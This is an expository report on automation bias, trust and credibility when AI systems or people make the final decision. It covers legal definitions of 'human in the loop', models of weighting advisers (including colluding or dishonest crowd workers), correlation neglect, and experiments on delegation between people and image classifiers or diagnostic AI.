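# Trust and automation bias when the AI decides and when a person decides

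## Who decides and who advises

Automation bias is the tendency to favour the output of an automated system and to discount evidence against it. For example, a driver may follow a navigation device past a barrier and onto a closed road. The problem first drew attention in aviation, and it now occurs wherever AI systems take part in decisions, including in hospitals, courts and hiring. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting automated advice that would have helped them. An AI system that takes corrections from people has a related problem, since some of those people will be wrong and a few will mean harm.

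Trust therefore matters in both directions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) uses a definition from research on automation, in which trust is the attitude that another agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. People who trust a system too much rely on it in cases it handles badly, while those who trust it too little leave a useful system unused. An AI system has no attitudes in this sense, but it can keep a numerical estimate of how often an adviser is right and honest, which serves a similar purpose. Such an estimate, whether made by a person or a program, is the adviser's *credibility*.

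### Two examples

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) starts with a system that recommends videos. People can help it by correcting inappropriate recommendations, but they can also deliberately feed it inappropriate material. Either way, the software combines their input with its own objective and shows a video without anyone having to approve the choice.

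In another example, a physician treats a diabetic patient for a knee injury and prescribes oral steroids for the pain. An AI system suggests that she reconsider, because steroids can raise the patient's blood sugar, but the decision is hers. She may keep the prescription because she judges that relieving the acute pain comes first. Or she may change it because the patient had never told her about the diabetes.

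In both exchanges, a person tells the software something, and the software updates and produces a suggestion. They differ in who has authority over the result. Natarajan and colleagues add that the physician's work would exist without the AI, which only makes the work more efficient or perhaps more effective.

A practical way to tell who decides is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. The recommender keeps showing videos, while the prescription stays as the physician wrote it. In an *AI-led* system, the AI drives the decision and people supply input, corrections or supervision. In a *human-led* system, a person makes the decision and the AI advises. The *decider* is the party whose judgment settles the case, and the *adviser* is the party whose input the decider may use.

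A single job or product can include some decisions made by the AI and others made by a person, so the label applies to each decision separately. Natarajan and colleagues sort a dozen tasks and class fraud detection as AI-led, although they describe software that flags suspicious transactions and people who confirm them. By the check above, a person decides about every transaction the software flags, while the software alone decides about those it lets through. Natarajan and colleagues partly allow for this by describing the two arrangements as nested. For example, spotting drug interactions is a well-defined task that suits automation, but it is part of general medical diagnosis, which needs a person in charge.

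### What people mean by "the loop"

Natarajan and colleagues reserve "human-in-the-loop" for AI-led systems and call human-led ones "AI-in-the-loop". *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022), a survey of systems that hand out small tasks to crowds of people, uses "algorithm-in-the-loop" for much the same kind of human-led system.

Lawyers use "human in the loop" far more broadly than machine-learning researchers do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. Their first example is a doctor who chooses whether to use an AI diagnostic tool, which is a clear case of "AI-in-the-loop". Aerospace engineers use the term for human-led systems, whereas machine-learning researchers use it for AI-led ones. For Hobbs and Li, in-the-loop means that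 the system takes no action without a person's approval, and on-the-loop means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and guides it.

Ordinary usage is closer to that of lawyers and engineers. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed a law on automated firing and discipline, which ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) described as requiring a human in the loop. The law itself, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for such decisions. An employer who relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. Colorado's 2026 statute on automated decisions is more explicit about the reviewer's authority. The reviewer must have the power to approve, modify or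 override the decision, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026). In *Preposition Salad*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) reasonably complain that inconsistent use of these terms leaves it unclear what kind of oversight anyone intends.

The labels "AI-led" and "human-led" avoid the clash of names but leave a harder problem, which Crootof and colleagues raise. Their legal definition of a human in the loop doesn't require the human to be effective, so a manager who signs every dismissal the software proposes still counts. The labels here have the same limitation because they follow formal authority. If a decider accepts whatever the AI recommends, the system still counts as human-led, even though the AI's recommendations determine every outcome. How often this happens has to be measured.

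Crootof and colleagues also warn that focusing on one decision hides the other people involved, such as those who design the system and choose its training data. They point out that an elevator has no operator but does have a passenger who picks the floor, so whether a human is "in the loop" depends on what one counts as part of the loop.

### What each decider has to judge

In an AI-led system, people advise, and the system needs a way to tell good advice from bad. An *adversarial adviser*, human or AI, gives input meant to bring about a wrong or self-serving decision. Natarajan and colleagues identify manipulation as a common danger, in which an adversary supplies false advice and the system acts on it. They propose that the system model the credibility of its human experts.

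Kashima and colleagues describe how operators of crowd-work systems judge workers' credibility. They mix questions with known answers into the work and score each worker on them. Some workers who were told to tick the normal mail ticked the junk mail instead and got nearly everything wrong, but their labels are accurate once the operator reverses them. A worker who clicks at random is much less useful, because no correction can make random answers informative. Credibility therefore depends on more than the number of right answers, and formal models of advice turn records of past answers into weights.

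Honest advisers can also all make the same mistake. Natarajan and colleagues include *conformity bias* in their list of biases for AI-led systems. People with this bias move their judgment towards that of others because others hold it. For example, a worker might mark a video harmless because four colleagues already have. A system that counts votes then records five opinions where there may have been only one, and it loses the usual benefit of asking many people, which is that their separate mistakes cancel out.

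In the human-led case, it is instead the physician who must judge the AI, so Natarajan and colleagues emphasize transparency and explanation. They also argue that a user who is in control is unlikely to trust a system that does not match her expectations. This is a form of *confirmation bias*, giving more credit to information that fits what one already believes. For example, a physician convinced that her patient has no chronic illness takes the diabetes warning for a mix-up in the records. If they are right, the physician would be least inclined to believe advice when it contradicts her, which is the only time it can improve her decision. She would also accept wrong advice without checking it when it matches her opinion.

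The authors call their work a "blue sky" paper, and it supports these claims with definitions, examples and reasoning, but no experiment. They say only that confirmation bias "could potentially" affect a user's willingness to trust. Their account of human-led decisions also leaves out automation bias. When the AI contradicts the physician, confirmation bias would lead her to keep her own judgment, while automation bias would lead her to defer to the AI. When the AI agrees with her, both would lead her to accept its advice, so an experiment can separate the two biases only in cases where she and the AI disagree.

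The paper is less consistent about where errors come from. When introducing AI-led systems, it attributes their trust problems mainly to biases in human experts and in data. In the closing discussion, it identifies their main weakness as bias in historical data and in the domain knowledge built into the model, and treats human interpretation of the output as an added risk of human-led systems. These accounts are partly compatible, because domain knowledge comes from experts, whose prejudices can enter the model while engineers build it. But the discussion omits people who advise a finished system, such as a viewer who flags a video, the paper's own first example. It seems better to say that both AI-led and human-led systems inherit the faults of their data and model, and that each adds others wherever people interact with it.

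How to test a system fairly also depends on whether the AI or a person decides. Developers usually score AI-led systems on accuracy, or on precision (the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of deserving cases that the system flagged). Natarajan and colleagues object to judging human-led systems on these figures alone and want evidence about outcomes, such as patients' health. They are right, because a warning system can score well by itself without improving prescriptions if physicians ignore it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

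### Adviser and supervisor

People in AI-led systems have two different jobs, advising and supervising, which Natarajan and colleagues treat as one when they write of humans who provide "corrections and supervision". An adviser provides input that the system has to weigh when it makes a decision. A supervisor monitors the system's decisions and can stop or reverse them. She has to judge the AI to do this, so her position is much closer to the physician's than to that of the viewer who flags videos. One person can hold both jobs. For example, a moderator's corrections may feed the recommender's next update, and the same moderator may also be able to take a video down.

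Automation bias can occur in AI-led systems as well as human-led ones. Researchers first studied it in people who monitored automation or worked with its aid, long before anyone classified AI systems by whether the AI or a person leads, and the early laboratory experiments gave participants both kinds of task. If the safety of an AI-led system depends on a supervisor noticing mistakes, its accuracy scores have the same limitation as those of a human-led system, because they don't measure whether people catch the AI's errors.

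The EU's AI Act covers both AI that decides and AI that advises. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The article names automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly where the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats the rule as disproportionate.

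### The errors in detail

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the physician withdraws the steroids because the system has confused her patient with a diabetic of the same name. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when she prescribes steroids to a real diabetic and no warning appears. Omission errors are harder to observe because a missing alert usually leaves no trace.

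*Complacency* means checking a system less because it usually works. For example, a pharmacist might stop opening patients' charts after a month of correct warnings. The idea overlaps with automation bias, and some researchers would merge the two. In this report, complacency refers to whether people look at the other evidence at all, while automation bias also covers looking at it and accepting the machine's answer anyway.

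Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, apply the distinction to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. They write that as an agent gains the ability to act, authority shifts from the person to the agent, and people step in only for exceptions and high-risk cases. They suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, this may indicate that the agent can safely take those decisions alone. But it may also indicate that the approver has become complacent and stopped reading, and the approval log looks the same in either case.

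*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. A physician who turns off all warnings after one false alarm also loses the correct ones. Hobbs and Li cite a study of an automatic system that steers aircraft away from the ground. One pilot in the study thought pilots would probably switch the system off after a single mistake. France's data protection authority, CNIL, pairs aversion with automation bias in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024). It complains that decision-makers become rigid, either accepting the system's suggestions blindly or rejecting them on principle, and that human intervention can then produce worse results than the system alone.

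*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first judgment one sees. An appraiser who reads the software's price before inspecting a house will set her own price closer to it than if she had inspected the house first. This doesn't require any particular trust in software, since a colleague's guess can have the same effect.

*Appropriate reliance*, the standard for judging all these errors, means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This takes more than knowing how often the adviser is right. Suppose a system issues 100 drug warnings and 90 are correct. A physician who accepts them all decides 90 cases correctly and makes ten commission errors. A second, knowing the 90 per cent figure, accepts 90 warnings chosen at random. On average, she accepts 81 correct warnings and rejects one wrong one, so she decides only 82 cases correctly. A third accepts exactly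 the 90 correct warnings. The second and third physicians agree with the AI equally often, so the rate of agreement alone cannot show whether someone relies on a system appropriately. To do better than accepting every warning, a person needs some information or skill that separates the bad warnings from the good.

The table sets out where errors can enter each arrangement.

| Source of error | AI-led system | Human-led system |
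|---|---|---|
| Data | Biased or faulty records shape decisions directly | The same records shape the advice, and the person may or may not notice |
| Model | A wrong output takes effect unless someone stops it | A wrong output becomes wrong advice |
| Adviser | People give mistaken, biased, copied or malicious input, or the system gives sound input too little weight | The AI is the adviser; its advice may be wrong, or someone may have designed it to mislead |
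| Interpretation | The system misreads a correction, or a supervisor misreads the output | The decider accepts bad advice, rejects good advice, or credits only what fits her beliefs |
| Supervision | The supervisor checks too little, misses what the system did not flag, or steps in too late | The decider does her own checking; a second reviewer, if there is one, can become complacent too |

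## Models of when to believe an adviser

A person who takes advice from an AI can do better than she would alone and still do worse than the AI, depending on how she handles disagreement. Suppose she and the AI each judge whether a mole is cancerous, and she makes the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. If they agree, she keeps her answer. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, since the question has only two answers, and whether she switches determines whether her final answer is correct.

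Let *a* be the share of right advice she accepts when it contradicts her, and *b* the share of wrong advice she accepts when it contradicts her. The accuracy of the person and the AI as a team is then

P(both right) + *a* × P(only the AI right) + (1 − *b*) × P(only the person right)

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to study people who received AI advice. Suppose two doctors, Lee and Shah, are each right in 75% of cases without help, and the AI is right in 85%. The AI's errors are independent of the doctors', so it is no more likely to fail on cases they get wrong. When the AI contradicts them, Lee accepts 60% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice, while Shah accepts 80% and 30%.

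| Case | Share of all cases | Lee decides correctly | Shah decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI both right | 63.75% | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Only the AI right | 21.25% | 12.75% | 17.00% |
| Only the doctor right | 11.25% | 6.75% | 7.88% |
| Both wrong | 3.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 83.25% | 88.6% |

Lee gains eight points from the advice, but her patients would do better if the AI decided alone. Shah beats the AI. The team does better than the AI when

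(1 − *b*) × P(only the person right) > (1 − *a*) × P(only the AI right)

The left side is the accuracy the doctor gains by rejecting wrong advice, and the right side is the accuracy she loses by rejecting right advice. Here, cases where only the AI is right are about 1.9 times as common as cases where only the doctor is right. To gain more than she loses, she therefore has to reject wrong advice at more than about 1.9 times the rate at which she rejects right advice. Lee's ratio is too low at 1.5 (60% of wrong advice against 40% of right advice), while Shah's is high enough at 3.5 (70% against 20%).

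A doctor who can't tell good AI advice from bad scores between 75%, if she rejects all of it, and 85%, if she accepts all of it. If she could tell perfectly, she would score 96.25%, assuming her errors and the AI's are independent. If she also got wrong every case the AI got wrong, she could score at most 85%.

### Discrimination and threshold

Lee could accept too little right advice because she is bad at telling right advice from wrong, or because she demands too much before she changes her mind. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each piece of advice gives her some impression of how sound it is, and that her impressions of right and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves. She accepts advice when her impression of it is above a threshold.

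Her *discrimination* (*d′*) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the peaks of the two curves. Her *response threshold* (*c*) is how convincing advice must seem before she accepts it. The formulas are *d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*a*) + *z*(*b*)], where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A negative *c* means she leans towards accepting advice. Lee has a *d′* of about 0.5 and a neutral threshold of 0, while Shah has a *d′* of about 1.4 and a slightly negative threshold.

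Lee could score higher than the AI without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. If she lowered her threshold until she accepted 93% of the right advice and 84% of the wrong advice, she would score 85.4%. That would be the best use of her limited ability to tell them apart, though anyone who saw her accept 84% of the AI's mistakes would probably suspect automation bias. Berger and colleagues conclude that, in general, people should accept more advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, and less when it is less accurate. In practice, people often accept too little. Berger and colleagues found that people accepted 34% of right advice that contradicted them and 20% of wrong advice. At those rates, Lee would score only 80%.

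Berger and colleagues also model an arrangement in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. If everyone's errors are independent, the tie-breaker sides with the AI 75% of the time when it is right and 25% of the time when it is wrong, and the arrangement scores 88.1%. But the independence assumption makes this calculation too optimistic. People and the AI tended to fail on the same cases, so real tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time.

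### How an AI should weigh advice

In an AI-led system, the program can weigh advice explicitly. Suppose the recommender from the previous section assigns a 70% probability to a video being harmless, so the odds that it is harmful are 3 to 7. A viewer then flags it as harmful. If she is right with probability *r*, whether or not the video is harmful, her flag multiplies those odds by *r*/(1 − *r*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each adviser gets a weight of ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)).

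If the system estimates that the viewer is 90% reliable, her weight is about 2.2, while the weight of the system's own confidence is about 0.85. Her flag therefore outweighs the system's confidence, and the probability that the video is harmless falls from 70% to about 21%. If the system instead correctly estimates that she is right only 20% of the time, her weight is about −1.4, and her flag raises the probability that the video is harmless to about 90%. A negative weight reverses her answers, as with the workers who ticked the junk mail. A viewer who guesses at random has a weight of zero.

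Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, trace these weights to work by Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. The weights are the best possible when each adviser errs at a constant rate and independently of the others. An adviser who is 60% reliable has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six of them to outvote one who is 90% reliable, whereas two would be enough in a simple majority vote.

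The same rule explains how a human decider can beat a more accurate AI. If Shah knew only that she is right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, under the rule she would always defer and score 85%. She can do better if she knows when her own judgment is unusually good. For example, if she is 95% sure about a kind of mole she has seen many times, she should overrule the AI on it, even if she can't find a flaw in its reasoning.

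### Estimating reliability without known answers

The system still has to find out how reliable each adviser is. It can test them on questions with known answers, but such questions can be expensive or unavailable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability without them. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

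The method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the doctors' reliability. It can start from the majority answer for each patient and score each doctor against those answers. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to doctors who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The full version estimates each doctor's error rates separately for each true answer. For example, one doctor might recognize every diabetic but also diagnose diabetes in a fifth of healthy patients. Her diagnoses of diabetes then need confirming, even though no patient she calls healthy has diabetes.

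How often advisers agree is evidence of how reliable they are. Two independent advisers with reliabilities *r* and *s* agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*). Suppose Ann and Bob agree on 74% of cases, Ann and Carl on 66%, and Bob and Carl on 62%. If each adviser's reliability is the same whatever the true answer, only two sets of reliabilities fit these figures. Either Ann is right 90% of the time, Bob 80% and Carl 70%, or they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time respectively. To choose between them, the analyst has to assume that advisers are on average better than chance.

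Two advisers give only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine how reliable each of them is. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine labels from two language models. It set the starting estimates from 400 labels supplied by people, and these labels had to provide the missing information about each model's reliability.

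### Advisers who collude

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that advisers err independently, and dishonest advisers can exploit this. Suppose that seven honest viewers each judge 70% of videos correctly, while three dishonest ones copy their answers from the same list, which is unrelated to the truth. Any two honest viewers agree on 58% of videos, but the dishonest three agree on all of them. If errors were independent, the most likely explanation for this perfect agreement would be that the three are almost never wrong, so the method treats their list as the truth. The honest viewers match the list half the time, so they appear to be guessing.

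A weighted vote can even be less accurate than a simple one. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated workers who tried to sabotage the labels. Weighted majority voting became less accurate than unweighted voting once saboteurs made up about 30% of the workers, although two probabilistic methods stayed accurate until the share of saboteurs reached about 35%.

Better methods can handle more colluders, up to a limit. Kleindessner and Awasthi give an algorithm that tolerates almost half of the workers colluding in any way they like. The rest must be independent and better than chance, and must number at least two more than half, or 52 out of 100. They also show that when only half of the workers are independent, two different accounts of who is reliable can fit the same data. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman,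 2017) proves that even if honest workers never make mistakes, a group of sophisticated adversaries can make itself indistinguishable from an equally large group of honest workers, so no method can tell the two groups apart better than chance.

A dishonest majority is worse still, because a decider who assumes that most advisers are honest will trust the wrong group. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that she can still find reliable advisers by rating a few items herself. In outline, reliable advisers give roughly similar ratings, so they form a large cluster. If a fifth of the advisers are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. The decider compares each cluster's ratings with her own on some randomly chosen items and keeps the cluster that matches best.

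The person who checks the raters doesn't have to judge more items as the number of raters or items grows, which makes the approach practical for large systems. She should judge her items after the raters have finished, so that they can't adapt to her choices. Her ratings may contain random errors but must be right on average. An AI that takes advice from strangers therefore needs some evidence of the truth that doesn't come from them, such as ratings from staff who review a random sample of videos.

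### Advisers who earn trust and then mislead

These methods assign each adviser a fixed reliability, but a dishonest adviser's reliability can change. One strategy Jagabathula and colleagues list is to label the first few tasks accurately and the rest at random. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) points out that a malicious worker can use the same strategy to pass a test given before the work starts.

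An adviser who builds a good record can then mislead a system many times. Suppose the system estimates her reliability from her past answers, adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to avoid extreme estimates. After 50 right answers, it puts her reliability at 51 out of 52, or 98%. She then starts to lie whenever the system assigns a 70% probability to the correct answer. Even if the system is given the correct answer after every case, she can overturn its judgment 21 times before her estimated reliability falls below 70%. If nobody checks the answers, she can continue indefinitely.

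The system could count only an adviser's last 20 answers, which would cut the number of successful lies to six. But its estimates for honest advisers would then be less accurate, since an estimate from 20 answers can easily be several points off. It also wouldn't stop an adviser who is honest about a hundred trivial cases and lies only about the one she cares about. Random checks throughout the work do better than a test at the start because she can't tell which answers are safe to falsify, though they still can't prevent her from lying once in a case that isn't checked.

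People who take advice from an AI have the same problem. Suppose a drug company supplies hospitals with software that gives sound advice for a year and then begins to favour the company's own products. By then, a physician may accept nearly everything it recommends, so both *a* and *b* are close to 1. That was harmless while the software was almost always right, but it now lets most of the bad recommendations through. An update or a new group of patients can also make a reliable system unreliable without anyone intending it. Unlike a program that only counts right answers, the physician can notice when a recommendation makes no medical sense, but not if complacency has stopped her from reading it.

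### Counting the same evidence twice

Colluders fool a program that wrongly assumes they are independent, and people can make the same mistake about an honest AI. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study this mistake, called *correlation neglect*, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A person treats the AI's recommendation as separate evidence even though it is partly based on information she already has.

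One of their examples involves a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines the patient and raises a flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%, because healthy people are so much more common. If both raise a flag independently, the probability is 83.1%. But if the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always reaches the same answer, its flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who neglects this correlation treats the AI's flag as new evidence and believes the probability is 83.1%, even though she knows exactly how often the AI is right.

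Amin and colleagues model when such a person is better off without the AI. She estimates a quantity, such as a patient's future blood pressure, and wants to minimize her average squared error. She and the AI each see some clues from a common pool. Seeing more clues raises their *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of their error. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that she already has. The precision of what she knows before seeing any clues is τ₀, that of her own clues is τ_H, and that of the AI's clues is τ_A.

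If the overlap is below one half, assistance always helps her, even though she double-counts. Above one half, it hurts her when

τ_A < (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

So the dangerous adviser is a weak AI that mostly repeats what the person knows. It adds little new information, and its agreement makes her too confident in the information she already had. For example, if τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1 and two thirds of the AI's clues overlap with hers, the AI makes her judgments worse when its precision is below 0.67. Between 0.67 and about 1.11, she and the AI together do better than either alone, and above 1.11 the AI does better by itself. If more than three quarters of the clues overlap, the pair does not do best at any level of AI precision.

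The harm in this model is fairly small. In the example, her average squared error never rises by more than about 2%, and the formulas imply that no choice of values can raise it by more than 12.5%. Double counting could do far more harm when a decision depends on a threshold. A doctor who treats anyone with more than a 50% chance of the rare disease would treat everyone that she and the duplicate AI flag, and over 90% of them would be healthy.

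A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never be worse off with the AI, because she could ignore whatever it repeats. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training people to notice shared evidence and training AI to predict what people miss. They also conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do best alone, but this assumes that people never learn to use it better. Other researchers' experiments support the idea that people neglect correlation. Amin and colleagues' paper is theoretical, and they leave measuring the overlap in real jobs to later work, so nobody can yet say whether a particular clinic is above or below one half.

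### What the models leave out

The team-accuracy formula treats *a* and *b* as constants, although they vary from case to case and from person to person. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, cite evidence that people's acceptance of advice depends on their confidence in their own answer and on the confidence the AI reports. They also count the time people spend working out who is right when the AI contradicts them. They suggest an AI that learns how a particular expert behaves and stays silent when its advice is unlikely to be worth the expert's time.

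The most accurate AI isn't always the best adviser, because it may be right mainly where the person is right too. Suppose Shah gets 75 of every 100 cases right on her own. An AI that is 85% accurate might get those same 75 right, plus 10 of the 25 she gets wrong. With her usual acceptance rates, she would score 83% using its advice. An AI that is 80% accurate might get 23 of her 25 mistakes right, but only 57 of the other 75 cases. At the same acceptance rates, she would score 88% with that AI.

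The formula also counts all errors equally, although missing a cancer is usually far worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who accepts every warning of cancer but questions every all-clear might lower her accuracy and still help her patients. Amin and colleagues leave out overconfidence and algorithm aversion, both of which would make a person give the AI too little weight. Underweighting the AI could partly offset double counting, or it could lose useful advice where there is little overlap.

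Both models also treat the person's own skill as fixed. In the team-accuracy formula, Shah forms her judgment before she sees the AI's, so it can't anchor hers, and her 75% accuracy doesn't depend on whether she has help. If complacency lowered that accuracy to 70%, her score with the AI would drop from 88.6% to about 87.3%, even if she judged its advice as well as before. She would still score higher than the AI alone, so it would be hard to tell from its accuracy figures and hers that she had begun to check less.

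## Experiments that change who leads

Most experiments on AI advice leave the person in charge throughout, so they can't show how the same people and the same AI would perform with the roles reversed. A few keep the task fixed and change who leads. Depending on the experiment, leading can mean choosing who handles a case, answering first or having the last word.

### Delegation in both directions

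In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues changed who hands out the work. They asked online workers to label 100 pictures of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, choosing from ten options for each. The two main experiments had 902 participants. The AI was an image classifier that gives each answer a score, which can serve as the probability that the answer is right. The scores were accurate on average: they predicted about 77 right answers, and the AI got 77.

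In one condition of the first experiment, people could label each image themselves or press a button to hand it to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was but never saw its answers, which counted as theirs. In another condition, the AI kept an image if its best answer scored at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and handed the rest to people.

| Arrangement | Images labelled correctly |
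|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |

Letting people delegate to the AI raised their accuracy by about two points, which could easily be chance, and they remained less accurate than the AI. The AI's accuracy rose by ten points when it could delegate to people. The researchers also combined the AI's answers with those of each of 146 people, and only three of these pairs scored below the AI alone.

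People could have gained more from delegating than the AI did. Fügener and colleagues calculated that the person, the AI or both were right on 89.9% of images, which is the score that perfect delegation in either direction would have reached. This means that only the AI was right on about 18% of images and only the person on about 13%. Delegating to people raised the AI's score by ten of a possible 13 percentage points, whereas delegating to the AI raised people's score by about two of a possible 18.

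The AI's advantage depends on its confidence scores being informative, so the researchers later tested it on blurrier images than it had trained on. Its accuracy fell to 54%, while people working alone were right 48% of the time. If the AI had delegated using a threshold of 50%, the pair would still have reached about 63%. Other kinds of AI may not produce equally useful confidence scores.

In these experiments, people in the AI-delegates condition labelled all 100 images, and the researchers applied the AI's rule to their answers afterwards. The experiments therefore didn't test how people behave when they receive only the images that are difficult for the AI. They might try harder, or they might resent the job and get careless.

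In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues tested this with 196 people, who each labelled 20 distorted images. Their AI had learned from earlier workers' answers to predict which images people would label correctly, and it handed over an image when it predicted that a person would do better. One group knew that the AI was choosing their images, a second received images chosen in the same way without knowing it, and a third received a random selection. The first group labelled 84.5% correctly and the second 83.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI would have scored only 60% on the images it handed over.

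When the researchers combined the informed group's answers with the AI's answers on the images it kept, the team scored 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone and 67.1% for people alone. These figures imply that the AI handed only about a sixth of the images to people. Knowing that software had assigned the work did no harm, at least over ten minutes of low-stakes labelling.

People who received delegated images were also more satisfied and more confident in their own ability. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy gain to this confidence. But the AI had picked images that it predicted people would get right, and that selection could explain both the confidence and the accuracy.

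Neither AI assessed its human advisers individually. Fügener and colleagues applied one threshold to everyone, although people working alone scored from 31% to 100%. The AI in the later study predicted what a typical worker would get right. A single estimate was good enough because most participants were competent and had no reason to mislead. Estimating each person's credibility could have let the AI send the difficult images to the best workers, and would have been necessary if some workers had been dishonest.

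### Why people delegated badly

Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations for people's poor results. People might not know a good rule for delegating, might not want to use the AI, or might not know which images they were likely to get wrong. They designed the second experiment, with 453 people, to distinguish between these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image rated below 4, and the software automatically delegated such images for a third group.

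| Group | Share of images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advised to follow the rule | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule applied automatically | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Advice more than doubled how much people delegated but barely changed accuracy. Even when the rule was applied automatically, people did no better than if they had handed all 100 images to the AI.

The paper attributes poor delegation to a lack of *metaknowledge*, the ability to judge what one knows. On the 59 images that at least 70% of people got right when working alone, people felt less certain about the harder ones and delegated them more often. On the 41 more difficult images, neither their certainty nor their delegation followed the difficulty. People sensibly delegated the images they felt unsure about, but they were often wrong about which images they should feel unsure about.

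Their certainty did predict their accuracy. Among the images that the free-choice group kept, people were right on 43% of those they rated 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. The rule may have gained so little partly because the images that made people unsure were difficult for the AI too. If people in the automatic group got 87% of their kept images right, the AI must have got only about 59% of the others right, far below its usual 77%. Delegating a difficult image helps only if the AI is better at it than the person, and she can't know that from her own uncertainty.

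Fügener and colleagues found little sign of algorithm aversion, because people delegated much more once they had a rule and applied it consistently. Some of their other results make this less convincing. People in the automatic group reported more certainty on difficult images than the other groups did, and the researchers suggest that some may have exaggerated to keep images away from the AI.

The results of a 2021 follow-up with 289 participants are harder to explain. About half the participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every image, but this feedback made almost no difference. People scored 54% with it and 53% without it, and delegated about 12% of images either way. The median participant delegated one image out of 100, although the AI was far more accurate than most of them. The authors attribute the low scores to careless workers during the pandemic,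 but a careless worker who was paid for each correct answer would have earned more by pressing the delegate button every time. Overconfidence or a preference for doing the task oneself could explain why people delegated so little, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### Who answers first

An experimenter can also leave the person in charge and change whether she or the AI gives an opinion first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues did this with 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with a custom prompt.

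In the AI-first group, 27 doctors could read the AI's analysis before they wrote their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference works. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. The system could also show both groups a table that compared the doctor's assessment with the AI's and listed criticisms of each diagnosis. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

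Doctors scored 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on which summary of its results is used. The 75% is the AI-second group's score on its first answers, not the score of a separate control group. The same doctors reached 82% on a second attempt, and some of them might have improved a little just by looking again.

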